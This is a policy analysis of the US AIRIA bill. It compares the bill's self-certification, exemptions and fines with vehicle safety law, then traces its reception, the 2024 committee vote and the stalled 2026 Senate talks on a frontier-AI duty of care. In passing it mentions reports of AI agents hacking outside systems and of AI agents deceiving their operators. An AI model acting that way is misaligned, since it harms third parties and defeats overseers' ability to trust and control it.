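Much of this procedure comes from the law under which American carmakers certify their own vehicles. That law's *Standards* section (49 U.S.C. 30111) requires the Secretary of Transportation to consider whether each new standard would be "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate" for the vehicles it covers. AIRIA uses the same three adjectives for standards on critical-impact systems. Its ban on false certificates follows the *Certification of compliance* section (30115), and its rules on temporary exemptions follow the *General exemptions* section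 (30113).

| | Vehicle law | AIRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Each standard must | be practicable, meet the need for vehicle safety and use objective terms | be practicable, meet the need for safe, secure and transparent operation and use objective terms |
| A standard takes effect | 180 days to one year after issue, unless there is good cause for another date | the same |
| The certificate goes to | the distributor or dealer, with a permanent label on the vehicle | the Secretary of Commerce |
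| A company may not certify if it has | "reason to know" that the certificate is false | "constructive knowledge" that it is false |
| Exemptions last | up to two years, or three in cases of economic hardship | for a "temporary" period of no fixed length |

An exemption under AIRIA would have let a company test a new feature that did not fit an existing standard, if the feature was at least as safe and secure as the standard required. For example, a face-recognition vendor might have applied because the official test did not suit its new matching method. The Secretary would have invited public comment and published the reasons for the decision.

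Vehicle law also allows exemptions for economic hardship, which AIRIA does not. Most vehicle exemptions are limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, while AIRIA sets no limit on how many copies of an exempt system a company may deploy. AIRIA does let the Secretary attach conditions to an exemption. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicles, now intends to use a similar power for self-driving cars. Under its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the agency could approve a limited area of operation and expand it as the driving software improves.

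Independent laboratories check carmakers' self-certifications by testing vehicles for NHTSA under published procedures, which manufacturers can use for their own tests. Manufacturers do not have to submit test data when they certify, but NHTSA advises them to keep it as evidence that they took due care. AIRIA did not provide for outside laboratories, although the "mechanism for determining compliance" in the 2024 plan could have included them. Critical-impact AI systems would also have been harder to obtain for testing. NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer, but a power company's control software is not for sale, and much of its behavior depends on the grid it is connected to.

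Cars also have better-established tests. A laboratory can drive two models into the same barrier at the same speed and compare the damage. Face recognition is fairly close to this, since a tester can count false matches on a fixed set of photographs, though poor pictures from real cameras may give worse results. A program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime is much harder to test, because nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released. Even vehicle tests do not always fit new technology. NHTSA (2020) addressed vehicles whose novel designs make the agency's own test procedures impossible to carry out.

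Vehicle law has further protections that the drafters did not copy. The U.S. Code section *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* bars anyone from selling a new vehicle that fails an applicable standard. AIRIA would have required a certificate but did not expressly forbid using a system without one.

The other is the recall for defects. According to NHTSA, a recall can follow either a breach of a standard or a defect in a vehicle that met every standard. The agency reports that recalls covered more than 29 million vehicles in 2024, and owners get the repairs free. Under AIRIA, the Secretary could have ordered a fix to a critical-impact system only if it broke the certification rules. If a certified grid controller had a dangerous flaw that no standard addressed, the Secretary could not have ordered a repair on that ground. This gap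 is bigger for AI than it would be for cars, because standards written over several years are likely to miss new kinds of failure. Repairs may be easier for AI, since a company can often update every copy it runs within a day.

### Fines, bans and court orders

When the Secretary learns that a system breaks the certification rules, the Secretary must notify the company and order it to fix the problem. Penalties follow only if the Secretary finds the company's response insufficient. The 15-day deadline for overdue high-impact reports does not apply here, so the Secretary decides how long to wait. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing this chance to fix violations without penalty.

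Nothing in the subsection on standards authorizes the Secretary to act against a critical-impact organization before the relevant standard exists. This restriction on early enforcement probably applies only to certification, but a company that had skipped its risk assessment would surely have cited it too.

The maximum fine in the 2023 text is the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation. A company with a $2 million contract to run face-recognition searches for a city's police could be fined up to $4 million if it certified a system that it should have known failed the standard, and then did not correct the problem. The $300,000 maximum applies only to contracts worth less than $150,000 and to violations that involve no transaction, such as those of an electricity company using software it wrote itself. The Future of Life Institute calculated that $300,000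 was 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue. It also pointed out that the bill does not make clear whether a company that skips an assessment commits one violation or one for each missing item.

The committee replaced the transaction with "the value of the artificial intelligence system product deployed". This covers software that a company builds for itself, but the bill does not explain how to calculate the value. For the face-recognition vendor, it might be the city's $2 million contract, which would leave the fine at $4 million. If it were the value of the whole product, sold to dozens of cities and worth $50 million, the fine would be $100 million. A court would probably have had to choose between the two interpretations.

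For intentional violations, the Secretary could also ban a company from deploying critical-impact systems. The 2023 text mentioned deployers of high-impact systems in this clause but did not let the Secretary ban them, a slip that the committee corrected. The Future of Life Institute doubted that the ban would be used much, since the government would need something like internal messages to prove intent. If the Secretary referred the case, the Attorney General could also ask a federal court to halt any violation of the certification section, intentional or not. The institute's analysis does not discuss this option.

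The 2023 text gave the Secretary no explicit power to investigate. The committee added one, which covers complaints from outsiders and from companies subject to the Act, as well as problems the Secretary discovers. But the exception for trade secrets and confidential business information also applies to these investigations, so an investigator might still not see the test results that matter most.

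The committee also named developers of critical-impact systems among the violators against whom the Secretary "shall take an action", but left them out of the clauses on fines and bans. A developer that refused to give a deployer the information it needed would therefore still not have been fined. However, the committee had also written that duty into the certification section, so the Attorney General could probably have asked a court to order the developer to provide the information.

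## How the bill was received and why it stalled

AIRIA won support from technology companies and free-market think tanks, partly because they feared stricter bills. Groups worried about dangerous AI also saw promise in it, but their most detailed analysis concluded that the bill trusted companies too much.

### Industry and the free-market think tanks

The Office of Senator Thune's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, a handout promoting the bill, includes four favorable statements. The most enthusiastic came from Gary Cohn, vice chairman of IBM, who expected the bill to ensure "a level playing field" for open-source and proprietary AI. In May 2023, IBM had asked the Senate to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and AIRIA took that approach. The bill also suited IBM's business, because a company that sells models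 for others to run would have left most of the reporting and certifying to its customers.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, welcomed the bill but asked the senators to define high-risk AI by use rather than sector. The 2023 text was open to that complaint because its infrastructure category covered whole industries, though the committee later narrowed the category. Two fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the bill struck a good balance between AI's benefits and consumer safeguards. The fourth statement, from the advocacy group China Tech Threat, praised the committee's work without endorsing any provision. The handout has no statement from a consumer or civil rights group, although the high-impact rules concerned people denied jobs, loans or apartments by software.

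The R Street Institute, which favors limited government, gave a longer and more mixed assessment in *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* It called AIRIA a "more reasonable starting point" than the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan, which it expected AI companies to defeat. R Street liked that the bill built on NIST's voluntary framework and added only limited enforcement, but worried that the Commerce Department might add so many certification requirements that it became a licensing agency in practice. The bill offered some protection against this by barring the Secretary from stopping a release based on the contents of a company's risk report.

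R Street also quoted an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, who thought the bill was "jumping the gun". She argued that it forced an accountability method from defense onto civilian industries with different needs, and that its coverage would be "incredibly broad". The point about defense is weak, because NIST's framework already recommended TEVV to organizations of every kind. Her worry about differences between industries is more serious, though the Secretary could presumably have written one standard for face recognition and another for power grids. The risk test would have kept the coverage narrower than she feared.

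R Street also asked who would be responsible for an open-source system that many people keep changing. AIRIA would usually have held the deployer responsible. A hospital that downloaded a free model and used it to rank patients would have had to file the report itself, possibly without help from the model's developers, who had never agreed to provide it. The level playing field Cohn described would therefore have been less level for users of models than for their makers.

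### The case for outside checks

In May 2024 the Future of Life Institute called AIRIA the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but said it would not protect adequately against catastrophic risks without amendment. It objected mainly to self-certification, under which companies would be "grading their own homework". It wanted independent assessors to check critical-impact systems, and argued that if the government could write testing standards in three years, it could also set up a way to verify compliance by then.

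The institute pointed out that the United States does not rely on self-certification for airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration does give the final approval, but it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' own employees. Car regulation, which the drafters used as their model, does rely on self-certification, but it includes outside testing that AIRIA lacked.

In 2023, Thune's office defended self-certification as a way to avoid bottlenecks. The committee's only concession to critics was to add an unspecified "mechanism for determining compliance" to the certification plan.

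The institute also proposed deleting the requirement that a system pose a significant risk to rights or safety, and presuming the risk from the system's function instead. It argued that a company could otherwise avoid the rules by maintaining that it had not expected any harm. This change would have done more for ordinary job applicants than for victims of a catastrophe. A supermarket chain, for example, would have had to report on its hiring program whether or not the program discriminated. The committee kept the risk requirement and made the part about rights harder to meet.

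The institute also wanted companies to hand over trade secrets when the Secretary needed them to judge a system, since other agencies routinely receive such information in confidence. It warned that the Secretary would not otherwise know what a company had left out. The committee narrowed the trade secret exemption but did not remove it. The institute had also asked for the advisory committee to include nonprofits working on safe and ethical AI, but the senators added unions of technology workers.

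### The committee vote

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of AIRIA by voice vote on 31 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Voice votes are not counted, so the record does not show how many members opposed the bill.

Several other AI bills passed the same day:

- the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, on standards and evaluation tools
- the VET AI Act, on voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems
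- the CREATE AI Act, on giving researchers access to computing power and data
- the TEST AI Act, and bills on AI education, public awareness and training for small businesses
- the Take It Down Act, on intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones

Hickenlooper and Capito, both sponsors of AIRIA, had also introduced the VET AI Act. That bill provided for voluntary outside evaluation, whereas AIRIA provided for self-certification of critical-impact systems.

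The Center for AI Policy's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) called AIRIA and three of the other bills "necessary safeguards" that would not hinder innovation. The center, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, described the votes as nearly unanimous. But the only AI bill with a recorded vote was the CREATE AI Act, which passed 19 to 7. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's director, said that Americans needed to be able to trust the general-purpose models they use every day. AIRIA would have done little to build that trust, because it regulated such models only in particular uses.

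Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, won an amendment that day to the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, directed against federal policies to make AI systems equitable. The amendment did not apply to AIRIA, but the committee's rewrite of AIRIA removed a phrase about managing harmful bias. The deletion would have pleased senators who shared Cruz's view, but without a committee report the reason for it is unknown.

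### Sixteen days

When Cantwell reported the bill on 18 December 2024, the Senate and the House had 16 days, including Christmas, to pass the same text before the 118th Congress ended. The quickest way through the Senate is unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Without it, a contested bill needs days of floor time and 60 votes to end debate, and senators were trying to avert a government shutdown that week. The annual defense bill, which often carries smaller measures into law, passed the Senate on 18 December without AIRIA.

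The committee's late report explains why the bill could not pass in December, but not why it stalled in the 140 days between the committee's approval and the report. Elections and recesses took up much of the autumn, yet Schumer, who controlled the floor, could have made time for a bill he considered urgent. Committees often report their leftover bills in the last weeks of a Congress, so the December filing did not mean a vote was near. All pending bills die when a Congress ends, so AIRIA's sponsors would have had to introduce it again.

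### How preemption changed the bargain

Thune became majority leader in January 2025, which gave him the main say over what reached the floor, and Cruz took over the Commerce Committee. Even so, Thune had evidently not reintroduced AIRIA by 14 September 2026, when, as Kight and colleagues reported, he was still working with Cruz to do so "hopefully soon".

Meanwhile, preemption had become the main dispute over AI in Congress, but neither version of AIRIA addressed it. A federal law that does not address preemption overrides only the state rules that directly conflict with it, so a state could have required its own audits of hiring software on top of AIRIA's reports. R Street had listed preemption as an unanswered question and noted that some industry groups were already asking for it.

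In 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Cruz led the effort in the Senate, but senators voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies that wanted reliable relief from those laws still needed Congress to act.

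This gave Democrats bargaining power. In 2023 Thune asked companies to accept light federal rules and offered them little in return. Three years later, many Republicans wanted to override state laws, and Democrats could demand strict federal rules in exchange. Cruz said that a federal standard would have to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", as reported in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). AIRIA's self-certification was unlikely to satisfy her.

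A House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a similar compromise. It would make large AI developers publish safety frameworks and would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the bill because of the suspension.

### The 2026 draft

Senate aides told Roll Call that the new Thune–Klobuchar bill built on the one the committee approved in 2024, but its reported contents were very different. On 11 September, Reuters published *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). It relied on aides and other people close to the talks to describe a draft that Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were negotiating. Three days later, Kight and colleagues described the Thune–Klobuchar bill in similar terms, saying it would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic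 risks and submit to federal oversight. The two reports almost certainly concern the same bill.

| | AIRIA, 2024 text | Draft reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | those in listed uses, such as hiring or running a power grid | the most advanced AI models |
| Main duties fall on | deployers | developers |
| What companies must do | report on high-impact systems; assess and certify critical-impact ones | design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks |
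| Power to stop a release | none on the basis of a risk report; bans only for intentional violations | the government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge it in federal court |
| State laws | not mentioned | states could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models |

The central idea was a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. For example, the developer of a model with extensive knowledge of biology might have to show that it had tested whether the model could help somebody make a weapon and had acted on the results. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering letting the Secretary of Commerce ask developers for proof of such precautions. A duty of care adapts to new dangers more easily than a written standard does, but it is harder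 for companies to tell when they have done enough.

The power to block a model came much closer to licensing than anything in AIRIA, since the government could have stopped a company from proceeding, although the company would not have had to apply for permission. The Future of Life Institute had asked for such a power in 2024, along with coverage of general-purpose models, and the committee had granted neither. By September 2026, Congress had heard reports of AI agents hacking outside systems and public warnings from researchers who had left leading companies. Thune, who in 2023 had warned against rushing into regulation, now told reporters that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me", though he still wanted a "light touch".

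The draft's main links to AIRIA were its sponsors and the Commerce Department's role. Nobody had published the text, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, so any comparison is provisional.

### Why the talks stalled

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz explained that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill".

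Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that one disagreement was over who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on verification and testing. Cruz spoke of "independent judges". Cantwell, who was outside the negotiations but had commented on the legislation, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. The laboratories have classified knowledge of weapons that a private tester would lack, but a private tester might be quicker and know more about how AI agents deceive their operators. Companies would also have reason to prefer a tester that could not block their products.

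A shortage of time made agreement harder. When Rozen wrote, the House was scheduled to meet for one week before the election and the Senate for three. But Thune had controlled the Senate's schedule since January 2025, and Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Thune and Cruz were therefore partly responsible for the lack of time in September, and it is the least convincing of the explanations.

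Republican reluctance mattered more. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, told Roll Call that he did not see a solution that would get a vote. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina who rejected Trump's dismissal of the danger, still thought regulation should start with the industry. According to several senators, Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, even as Thune was telling reporters about his bill. Thune himself wondered aloud whether it would get "any traction".

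Trump had called the concern about AI a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Thune and Cruz continued the talks after that, but Trump's opposition made concessions harder for Republicans, who would have had to defy their own president for a bill he might veto. Preemption of state laws could have given them a reason to do so, but the draft offered it only for certain risks, such as the use of AI to design weapons, while the companies objected to the patchwork of state laws more broadly. Widening the preemption would probably have lost Democratic votes, which Thune needed to reach 60. Disagreement over how much preemption Republicans should get in return for concessions, which Trump made harder to resolve, explains the stall better than the lack of time does.

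### After the midterms

After the election on 3 November, Thune and Klobuchar were both due to leave the positions that had made their partnership useful. Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*), so Thune would lose control of the Senate floor in January. Klobuchar was elected governor of Minnesota and indicated that she would appoint her own temporary successor (CBS News, 2026, *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor*). That senator would serve until a special election in November 2027.

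Cruz had left open the possibility of a committee session after the election, but a bill approved then would have had almost as little time left as AIRIA had in 2024. By 4 December, attention had shifted to what Democrats would do with their new majorities, the subject of the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

By then, two of AIRIA's Democratic sponsors were asking for more than the bill offered. Luján had called in September for a special Senate committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a letter of 19 November to the candidates for majority leader, Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and proposed a similar committee, strong third-party evaluation and perhaps a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van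 Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership, answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies.

Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Commerce Committee again, had published her own framework in October. Under it, NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies complied. The framework also mentions AI in "consequential decisions", the subject of AIRIA's high-impact rules, but it contains no legislative text. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would still need Republican votes to reach 60. Trump could also veto whatever they passed.
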